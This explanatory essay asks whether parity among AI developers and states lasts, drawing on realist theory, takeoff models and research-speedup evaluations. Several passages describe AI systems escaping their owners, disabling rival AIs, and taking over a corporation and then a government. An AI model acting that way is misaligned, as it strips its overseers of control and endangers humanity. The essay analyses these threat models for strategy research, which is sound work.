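# Does rough parity among AI systems last, or does one come to dominate?

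## What parity, dominance and stability mean here

Suppose two American and two Chinese companies run AI systems of about the same ability, with none more than a few months ahead. Several things could end this parity. One company might turn its research over to its own AI systems and improve faster than the others can follow. A government might take over a company on its soil and use the systems against a rival government. An AI system might escape its owners and disable its competitors. The four companies might also, with their governments' backing, pool their work in a single project, which would end the parity without any of them losing. Or the parity might last for decades, with the lead passing from one company to another. Researchers in AI strategy have argued since the early 2000s about which of these to expect. They take much of their vocabulary from political scientists, who ask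 the same question about states.

The outcomes carry different dangers. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a single world authority could prevent arms races that many independent powers may be unable to prevent. But if that authority goes bad, the whole civilization does too, without the better-run neighbors that people can move to, or that a bad government can copy, today. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who have modeled conflict among AI systems, tentatively prefer several powerful AIs to one. They imagine a world in which each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single all-powerful AI would then have only a 10% chance of being humanity's ally, while a large population of AIs would almost certainly include some allies, about a tenth of the whole, and humans could join coalitions with them. The two philosophers grant that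 a long war among AIs could kill humans as bystanders, so their preference depends on such wars being rare.

### Three kinds of actor

An actor here is any competitor, whether an AI system with its own goals, a firm, or a state. Arguments that hold for one kind of actor often fail for another.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume AI systems that plan, seek power and improve themselves, and they ask whether the first such system could disable the next before it had a defense ready. A firm's position is different because it is subject to a government. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group. In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), doubted that an economically dominant firm could start taking the world's resources. He thought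 it more likely that somebody would confiscate the firm's assets by force.

Most of the literature on parity and dominance is about states, which have no government above them. Realists, political scientists who stress competition and conflict, treat states as the principal actors in world politics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*. Their evidence therefore applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy is strongest where states own or direct the AI, and weakest for AI systems acting alone, which can copy themselves and have no history of wars to study.

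A very capable AI also need not be an actor. Grace points out that the copies of one AI program might together outproduce the rest of humanity without anyone dominating, because different customers control different copies. Grace adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

Writers on AI call a world unipolar if one actor dominates, and multipolar if it has several actors and none can dominate the rest. They do not always count the same actors. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than people. The online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts nations. It classes a world in which AI has destroyed or disempowered humanity separately, as an existential catastrophe, however many AIs run it.

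### Parity in what

Parity means that no actor's AI capability is far enough ahead to let it overcome the others. People who call two developers level usually mean that their best models score about the same on tests. This comparison leaves out computing power and deployment. If two firms have equal models but one has ten times as many chips, that firm can run roughly ten times as many copies, or ten times as many experiments toward the next model. A state can have the world's best model without having changed how its army and factories work, and a state with a slightly older model and a great many robots may be more dangerous.

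Parity also does not require equal amounts of anything. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that countries reach nuclear parity once they have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, even if their arsenals differ widely in size and quality. He credited China with five to seven missiles able to hit almost any American target and a dozen or more able to reach the west coast, a tiny force compared with the American one. Waltz thought China might already have reached parity, because an American government that struck first would risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if it had missed any launchers. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it has a similar threshold, a level of capability at which an actor is safe even if it trails its rivals.

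### Persistence and peace

Someone who calls parity stable may mean persistence, where parity continues and no actor comes to dominate, or peace, where the actors do not fight a major war. Either can occur without the other, since actors can fight a major war and remain at parity, or one can come to dominate without such a war.

Europe's balance of power persisted for some four centuries, but without much peace. Waltz lists Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler as the rulers who tried to dominate the continent. Other states armed or allied against each of them, and none succeeded, but stopping them involved the Napoleonic wars and two world wars.

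East Asia is the usual example of the reverse. The political scientist David Kang counts only two large-scale conflicts between China and its neighbors Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841, according to USC Dornsife's *Strong China Has Meant Peace in East Asia, Not Conflict*. China was by far the strongest, and the others formally accepted a lower rank while largely running their own affairs. However, Kang's own article for the Association for Asian Studies describes endemic conflict between these states and the seminomadic peoples to China's north and west. Hui, in *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, also disputes the cause of the peace, and argues that it followed after each dynasty learned that campaigns in Vietnam or Korea could bankrupt the treasury and drive peasants to revolt. If Hui is right, China's dominance was peaceful partly because it was incomplete.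 The case still shows that one power's dominance can coexist with long periods without major war.

The argument over American power after the Soviet collapse involved the same distinction. Waltz called unipolarity the least durable arrangement, because a dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and because weaker states fear what it may do later, however moderately it behaves now. Wohlforth (1999) answered in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. These are separate claims, and Monteiro observes in *Unrest Assured* that the writers who expected unipolarity to end soon had shown little or no interest in whether it was peaceful while it lasted. Forecasts about AI parity need to address both how long it will last and whether it will be peaceful.

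### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom calls a lead that ends parity for good a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. One member of Grace's reading group proposed that the United States may have had such an advantage with its first atomic bombs and chose not to use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great deal of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed after losing a few cities. The reply seems right, at least for the handful of bombs that existed in the first year. Domination can take far more than the power to destroy, as the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, also notes. The superiority required also changes over time, so a weapon that could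 have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By Bostrom's definition, it can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforces itself once enough agents follow it. A singleton can contain any number of independent people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He also thought it might then last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every challenge.

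A decisive strategic advantage is a capability and a singleton is a political order, so either can exist without the other. An actor could hold the advantage and give it up, as a state does in one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, using its superintelligence to grant all humans a roughly equal say in the future. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to press such an advantage. A singleton could also arise from broad support, without conquest, if enough people came to think that only a world authority could solve problems such as arms races.

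This second route causes much confusion over terms. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also describes the nuclear powers merging all advanced AI work in one inspected data center and building a superintelligence that serves all their governments. The essay classifies this outcome as multipolar because no nation dominates another. If that superintelligence held final authority, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The governments would still have equal shares in the result, but there would no longer be separate AI powers with rough parity among them.

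### Ideas borrowed from the study of states

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any government above states, not disorder. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls the result a self-help system, in which each state has to look after its own survival. AI systems that no human authority could restrain would be in the same position with respect to one another.

Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, even when it means them no harm. A government that builds a huge data center to defend its networks could also use it to break into other people's. A rival that cannot tell what the data center is for will want one too.

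Balancing means that weaker actors arm or ally to stop the strongest from dominating. Waltz expected balancing to recur whenever power became lopsided, but conceded that realist theory cannot predict when. A delay of twenty years may not matter much for states, but it would be too long if an AI lead can become decisive within one year, whatever the historical record of balancing shows.

The offense-defense balance compares the resources or time needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. If attacking is much easier, a small lead may be enough to eliminate a rival, but if defending is easier, an actor can survive even when it is far behind.

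A power transition occurs when a rising actor catches up with or overtakes the strongest one. The standard example comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who thought that Sparta went to war in 431 BC because it feared Athens's growing power. Many such fears stem from a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it has grown stronger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a proposal with this problem from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He would have the United States wait until it is clearly going to win the AI race, then promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepts limits on the spread of the technology. China would be relying on that promise when it could no longer punish the United States for breaking it. A state that foresees this position may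 prefer preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes stronger.

Political scientists disagree about whether equal power keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theorists think it does because, as EBSCO's *Balance of Power* summarizes, equal strength restrains each side, while the dominance of one power can bring instability and conflict. Power transition theorists, beginning with A. F. K. Organski in *World Politics* (1958), argue nearly the opposite. They expect peace while one state is clearly ahead, and see the greatest danger of war when a dissatisfied challenger draws level. The war between Athens and Sparta fits both theories. EBSCO's entry cites it as a case of one power's dominance leading to conflict, and the political scientist Graham Allison drew on the same war to name the "Thucydides trap", the danger when a rising power rivals an established one. Deciding between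 the theories therefore requires evidence from many power transitions. For AI, balance-of-power theory implies that a world of evenly matched powers would be safe, while power transition theory implies that it would be dangerous.

### Four views of what happens to parity

1. A lead feeds on itself: the first actor to automate AI research improves faster and faster, until no competitor can catch up.
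2. Rivals catch up and combine: a leader's methods spread, the rest of the world has more resources than any one group, and those who trail form coalitions.
3. Parity lasts only if rivals defend it with threats, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.
4. Parity ends in an agreement, through a joint project or a treaty that puts one shared authority in place of separate AI powers.

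The last two can occur in sequence. In another scenario from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a MAIM standoff keeps the leading nations at parity until they sign a treaty. AI systems then enforce the treaty, and everyone can verify those systems' compliance.

The four views differ largely on factual questions. How much does AI speed up AI research, and how quickly do the results leak to competitors? Could a leader strike before the next AI had a defense ready, and does advanced AI make attack or defense easier? A state with an overwhelming lead in AI may still be unable to stop a retaliatory nuclear strike. A leader might also come to dominate without fighting, by outgrowing everyone else's economy, if growth driven by AI compounds fast enough. The remaining questions are whether weaker actors combine against the strongest in time, and whether an actor that sees itself falling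 behind attacks, bargains or gives way.

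## The view that an AI lead feeds on itself

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether parity lasts depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period he called the takeoff, and on how far the next project trails the leader. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest competitor is three months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, several projects will go through it at the same time. Takeoffs of a few months or years could produce either outcome, and most of the later argument is about these.

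Leads in technology are common and usually temporary. People who expect an AI lead to last point to recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. A company with the best AI model can use it to speed up work on the next one, whereas a carmaker with the best engine still designs its next engine at the usual speed.

### From a lag in months to a gap in capability

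In the central mechanism, faster progress widens the leader's advantage in capability even if the follower's time lag stays the same. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, six months later. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, because capability doubles six times during the lag. In general, the ratio of their capabilities is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

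| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Leader's advantage with a one-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.12 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.26 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

Capability here means a quantity that can double, such as the amount of research a fixed stock of chips can do. A 64-fold lead in capability does not make an actor 64 times stronger in a war or a market, and it may or may not be enough to dominate.

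Faster progress alone also does not widen the gap. If progress speeds up sixfold and the lag falls from six months to one, the leader is still ahead by a factor of two. So the view holds only if the lag shrinks more slowly than the doubling time.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake he found in it

Bostrom's front-runner scenario is most convincing if takeoff is very fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that one project could get decisively ahead even in a slower takeoff, which he described as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He restated the argument and withdrew part of it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage).

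Kokotajlo thinks industrialization made a thirty-year lead in technology enough to conquer everyone else, which it had not been for much of the past. His example in 2019 was the Germany of 1939 facing the world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of roughly four months to three years should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did before. Leads of that length are reasonably common today, so a project would only need to keep an ordinary lead for a few years while progress sped up.

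One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because European industry in 1910 could not have supplied them. A similar limit seems to apply to AI, since a lead in designs is worth less to an actor without the factories to use them.

Kokotajlo himself found a different mistake, in the step where the project keeps its lead. He had treated the number of ideas only the leader had as if it were a length of time. Suppose the whole field finds 100 ideas a year. A leader with 100 secret ideas is then a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and it needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

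He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and supplying 90% of the acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that a leader responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a takeoff, almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

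The correction does not refute the view for a leader that does much of the world's research itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined the corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, probably after its own AIs had taken over the corporation. Christiano, who disagreed with Kokotajlo mostly about companies, accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

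Another reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the leader's advantage in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a better model would probably measure the lead in ideas. The wind would then protect the followers less, because the leader's stock of secrets keeps growing even as its lead in months shrinks.

Other forces also affect the lag. A company that keeps its discoveries secret gives up income from selling them, and spies or departing employees may take them to rivals anyway. But the known leader attracts talent and investment, can lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, and may learn from having more users. A company can also sell the use of a model without revealing how it made the model, so it gives up less income by keeping its methods secret. When Kokotajlo first weighed these forces, he thought the lead was, if anything, more likely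 to lengthen. After finding his mistake, he thought the forces favoring the leader would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinkage.

### Leads between states

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) applies similar arithmetic to the United States and China. He estimates that the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, two or three years would bring as much progress as 20 or 30 did before, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence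 could be as decisive as the coalition's.

He also considers a faster case, in which a lead of only months might be enough. The leader would have substantially superhuman systems while its rival's were still roughly human-level. The leader might not need to build a new army first, because superhuman hacking alone could shut down the rival's forces.

The Gulf War, in which the side with a large technological lead destroyed an army in open desert within days, is a favorable example. In 2001 the United States was at least as far ahead of the Taliban, but its lead did not give it lasting control of Afghanistan, which the Taliban governed again twenty years later. Aschenbrenner also thinks the American lead is vulnerable. He expects China to steal the key algorithms, or the trained models themselves, unless American laboratories become much more secure. China could then start its own intelligence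 explosion, and might get through it sooner if it took fewer precautions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the feedback an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without people. They imagine an owner making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace, the equivalent of a million human researchers. Even if this labor sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The first mover's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely. At worst, it would give one state what they call a strategic monopoly, which would upset even the nuclear balance.

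With a tenfold speedup, a capability that now doubles every six months would double every 18 days. A follower still six months behind would then trail by ten doublings rather than one, or a factor of about 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect rivals to wait for this to happen, and their strategy relies on MAIM, the threat of sabotage.

### Whether research would speed itself up

All these scenarios assume that progress accelerates once AI does the research. Kokotajlo's simplified model does not fully meet this assumption. Each project in it works at a speed proportional to its number of ideas, so its stock of ideas doubles at regular intervals. If two projects share no ideas, the ratio between their stocks never changes, although the difference grows. The ratio would grow only if each doubling came sooner than the last.

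Whether an AI lead feeds on itself depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes the research workforce more productive, but each discovery uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the balance as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do.

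Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that no other input matters. A laboratory has to multiply its cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r) to double its efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling the chips do twice as much research per month, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2 each takes about 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 about 19% more.

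These small percentages compound. If two identical laboratories start six months apart, learn nothing from each other, and each take six months to double their efficiency the first time, the leader is twice as efficient when the follower starts. By the time the follower has doubled its efficiency ten times, the leader is about 13 times as efficient if r = 1.2, but only about 14% more efficient if r = 0.8. In the second case, a doubling by then takes nearly three years, so a six-month head start makes little difference. The feedback loop can therefore widen a lead when r is above 1 and almost erase it when r is below 1.

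Eth and Davidson think the available data favor a value somewhat above 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range is too wide to settle the question. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the EA Forum, experts disagree so much because they lack strong evidence, and the studies so far have relied on flawed data and models. For example, AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the past gains.

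### Computing power and experiment time

Critics think the calculation with r goes wrong by ignoring every input except research effort. AI research also depends on experiments, which take chips and time. A company with a million automated researchers still has to train models to find out which of their ideas work.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose research output equals 2/(1/L + 1/K), where L is research labor, K is the computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. Extra labor then does little to make up for a shortage of chips. If L rises to a million and K stays at 1, output does not quite double. Suppose instead that output equals the square root of the product of L and K, which lets labor replace chips much more easily. The same increase in L then raises output 1,000-fold. In the example from Hendrycks and colleagues,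 a million researchers produce a tenfold speedup, which already assumes quite a severe bottleneck.

Better researchers can get around some of the shortage. They can choose more informative experiments, stop the bad ones early and try ideas on small models first. Software that runs AI more efficiently also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. But the benefits of some ideas appear only in a full-sized model, and a three-month training run is hard to shorten.

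If chips do limit research, parity depends more on who owns them. A better model helps its owner less when there is no spare computing power to test the ideas it produces, so a lead in software compounds slowly if at all. A lead in chips could still last for years, because rivals need that long to build power plants and chip factories. An actor with slightly worse models and many more data centers might then pull ahead.

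### A model with several laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts research difficulty, delays and the exchange of ideas into one model. At its center is a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment. The last term, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1.

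This threshold also applies to leads. Burtsev measures capability by how much more cheaply AI completes a fixed set of research tasks, using a logarithmic scale on which a gap corresponds to a ratio. If two otherwise identical laboratories share nothing, the ratio between them tends to grow while R is above 1 and shrink while R is below 1. In the basic model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without moving R across the threshold, so a laboratory can improve very quickly without its lead compounding.

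Delay limits how fast a gap can grow because, however intense the research, an improvement has to go into a successor model before it can help with the next one. The gap's growth rate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of R divided by that delay. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the gap on the logarithmic scale takes at least ten months to double. A leader that is 2 times ahead would then be at most 4 times ahead after ten months and 16 times ahead after twenty.

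R also falls as a line of research runs out of ideas, so the acceleration may be brief. Burtsev's scenarios differ only in the value of a. In one with modest feedback, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and drops back below 1 well before artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI can mean broad competence across a specified set of important tasks. Going from AGI to superintelligence then takes nearly 12 years. Stronger feedback cuts this to 2.7 years, and the strongest to 0.45 years, or a little over five months. Bostrom's comparison applies to these times. If a follower were six months behind on the same path, its lag would matter little in the 12-year case. In the fastest case, the leader would reach superintelligence just before the follower reached AGI.

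Burtsev then models three competing laboratories that mostly keep their work to themselves. The leader has an R of exactly 1 from its own research, and the other two are below 1. Their capabilities gradually diverge as the leader's stronger feedback accumulates over each cycle. The first laboratory reaches AGI after 10.4 years, and the first superintelligence arrives after 16.5.

In the open version, none of the three laboratories could sustain acceleration alone, but each learns a great deal from the others. Burtsev gives them 20% less research effort and a longer delay. They still reach both points sooner, at 9.8 and 12.6 years, because an advance in one laboratory improves research in the others, and some of the benefit returns to the first. A laboratory that cut itself off would lose most of the acceleration, which is a problem for a leader planning to hoard its discoveries unless it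 can keep learning from the others.

Burtsev calls all the strategic parameters illustrative and says no direct measurements constrain the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. The years above therefore depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that an industry can accelerate without its leader pulling away, and for identifying what researchers would have to measure to distinguish industry-wide acceleration from a growing lead.

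### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made some of those measurements in *TasteVal*, which tested how well models choose experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. They wrote eight new, open-ended tasks meant to represent research at leading AI companies. In each task, the model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

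The two researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They scored each model by how much experimental computing, counted in sequence, it needed to match the expert's result. A model that needed half as much as the expert had a multiplier of 2. Of the 20 models they tested, released between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert's.

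This bears on the bottleneck objection, because a laboratory that needs fewer experiments is less short of chips. But a multiplier of 2.3 does not make AI research as a whole 2.3 times faster, because the test gave every model its research problem, took the coding as fixed, and left out the largest training runs, which need far more than 40 chip-hours.

The trend is harder to interpret than the level. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months (with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn used the scores models had reached by the end of a run, they found no break in the trend and a doubling time of 14.6 months. The choice of measure matters a great deal for parity, because a six-month lead puts the leader 4 times ahead if the doubling time is three months, but only about 1.3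 times ahead if it is 14.6 months.

Other tests suggest that AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, and the estimated figure for another human researcher was 77%. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. The feedback can continue while people choose the questions, but their time will limit it more as everything else gets faster.

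None of these tests compares a leading company with its followers. TasteVal compares the best model of each period with human experts, so its trend would look the same whether one company was pulling ahead or four were advancing together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much a lead helps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

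If one company had Fable 5 to itself while its competitors had only something like Opus 4.6, its researchers would have worked 1.8 times as fast as theirs on this task, which is the kind of advantage the view predicts. But this was a small pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and a company's overall progress would speed up less if it also had to wait for chips and training runs. The advantage would also shrink once the company put the model on sale, since researchers elsewhere could then use it within the seller's terms. For a lead to feed on itself in this way, the leader has to keep its best research models private long enough to build their successors, and do so again with each generation.

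The 2026 evidence best fits the leading companies speeding up together, but that alone would not preserve parity. If they all accelerate and the lags between them stay the same in months, the ratios between their capabilities will grow even if their ranking doesn't change. Parity would last only if the lags shrank about as fast as progress sped up.

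## The view that rivals catch up and combine

Some people expect parity to last even without treaties or threats. They think the lags between competitors will shrink, or at least stay too short to matter. Copying a method usually costs less than inventing it, and companies that sell their technology can spend the income on more chips. A leader that keeps everything secret gives up that income, and even if it stays a few months ahead, that may not be enough to dominate anyone.

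### How far ahead is far enough?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They picture AI capability as a series of numbered levels. People who want their country to race seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival one level below. They think progress may be too gradual for this. A very advanced AI might easily beat today's AI but have no decisive edge over AI one level below it. To gain that edge, its owner might have to reach level 30 while competitors were still at level 15.

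Kokotajlo once used chess ratings to compare the military strength of states. A chess player rated 40 points above an opponent has only a slight advantage, with an expected score of about 56%. A 400-point lead raises that to about 91%. But war may have thresholds that chess ratings lack. If an AI can break into nine-tenths of a rival's military networks, the rival can still fight back, but a slightly better AI that can break into all of them might win outright.

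The argument also doesn't show that a follower is safe if its lag in months stays the same while progress speeds up. Once each level takes only 12 days, a follower six months behind trails by 15 levels.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons why a useful lead may be hard to get. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mostly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to build them rapidly. They also cite the argument that each further gain from more data and computing power requires a larger increase in them than the last, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. They grant that better algorithms might escape these diminishing returns.

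An intelligence explosion could still carry the leader through many levels in a short time. The two philosophers answer that such fast progress would make it more likely that nobody could control the leading AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does little to show that parity lasts, because an AI that escaped its owners and took over would also end parity.

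### The price of secrecy

In Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, the leading project used everyone's public research while keeping its own discoveries secret. Christiano replied that this is expensive, because companies charge others to use their inventions and spend the money on developing more. A leader that refuses to sell will have less money than its ordinary competitors, so it will buy fewer chips and fall behind. It will also have to pay for its competitors' private technology. And if its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, Christiano thought, it could take over the world by selling products and would not need to keep its discoveries secret.

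Kokotajlo agreed that a hoarder loses in the long run, but he thought a few years would be enough. At the time, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered. Investors or governments might do the same for a project that seemed close to human-level AI.

During a takeoff, though, a hoarder's funding could fall far behind its rivals' within a few years. Suppose the industry's revenue triples every year and companies spend it on chips. If a hoarder starts with the same budget as its rivals and its backers can't increase it, after three years it will have a twenty-seventh of a rival's budget. When readers pressed him on this, Kokotajlo accepted that backers who could afford the leading project one year might be poor by comparison a few years later. The project would still have its secrets, but its lead would shrink as its funding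 fell relative to its rivals'.

A company that sells only the use of its model avoids much of this cost, and a government can avoid nearly all of it. Kokotajlo imagined a state that taxes a booming AI economy and gives the money to a single secret project, whose budget grows with the economy even though it sells nothing. Christiano's reply therefore works best against a private company that hides its work completely and, as he accepted, much less well against a large state.

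### Leaks at human speed

A well-funded project still has to keep its secrets, and Kokotajlo expected leaks to become slower relative to the pace of research. AI progress might run 10 to 100 times faster, he argued, but leaks and spying would speed up only a little, because they would still depend on people working in ordinary companies and governments. Spies take years to rise to a useful position. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years than the United States to build an atomic bomb. If a secret takes a year to leak and research speeds up tenfold, the follower receives it after the leader has made what used to be ten years of progress.

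He went further in a later discussion, arguing that once AIs do all the leader's research, no human employee will know the important secrets, so rivals will have nobody to hire away or bribe. He also expected a leader well into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack.

One critic answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, because the copier has AI too and starts with more clues, such as the product itself. This argument is convincing if the copier's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, but Kokotajlo was thinking of followers with much weaker AI, or with only human engineers. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with several colleagues, the leader's algorithms at one point improve 100 times faster than normal. He estimated that the AI of a project six months behind would still fall short of the best human researchers at that point. The critic guessed that a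 six-month lead during such rapid progress might be worth 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and conceded that reverse engineering might then be too slow.

But the critic added that the followers would get similar AI once the explosion ran out of easy improvements. If robots and factories then took many more years to build, the followers could still catch up. So slow leaks may give a leader a large but temporary advantage, and the outcome depends on what the leader can do in that time.

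Kokotajlo was less sure of the overall effect after he found the mistake in his original argument. In a discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that slow leaks would definitely help the leader, but that he did not know whether they would outweigh the way leads automatically shrink as progress speeds up. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

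Another reader pointed out that when a secret project shares nothing with its own country, only the project is ahead. Such a project is more like a single company sent back thirty years than like the Germany of 1939 in Kokotajlo's example.

### Whether the followers would combine

Followers could also pool their resources, but Kokotajlo doubted that this would work well. A broad coalition contains many people who might leak or sell its secrets, so the leader could use the coalition's ideas without giving up its own. To prevent this, the coalition would have to restrict its secrets to a few people, which would make it resemble another secretive project. He also pointed out that the second- to tenth-strongest states could usually defeat the strongest together but seldom try. He expected two or three blocs of almost equal strength to form instead, which would still be parity, but among fewer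 and larger actors.

Christiano didn't think the followers needed a special organization. The coalition he described looked much like the existing world economy, with companies paying each other for technology and the hoarder left out. He argued that a project would already need a large fraction of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states.

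The division of computing power supports his view more for companies than for countries. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had about 15%. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. If one American company tried to dominate, the others could join the coalition against it, and the coalition would then have far more computing power than the leader. If the United States itself tried, all other countries combined would have only about a third as much computing power as it does, based on the May 2025 shares.

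Those countries would have other ways to apply pressure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Either company could refuse to supply whoever was trying to dominate, or demand a large share of the profits. But a company that refused would lose its best customer, so each might prefer that someone else take the risk.

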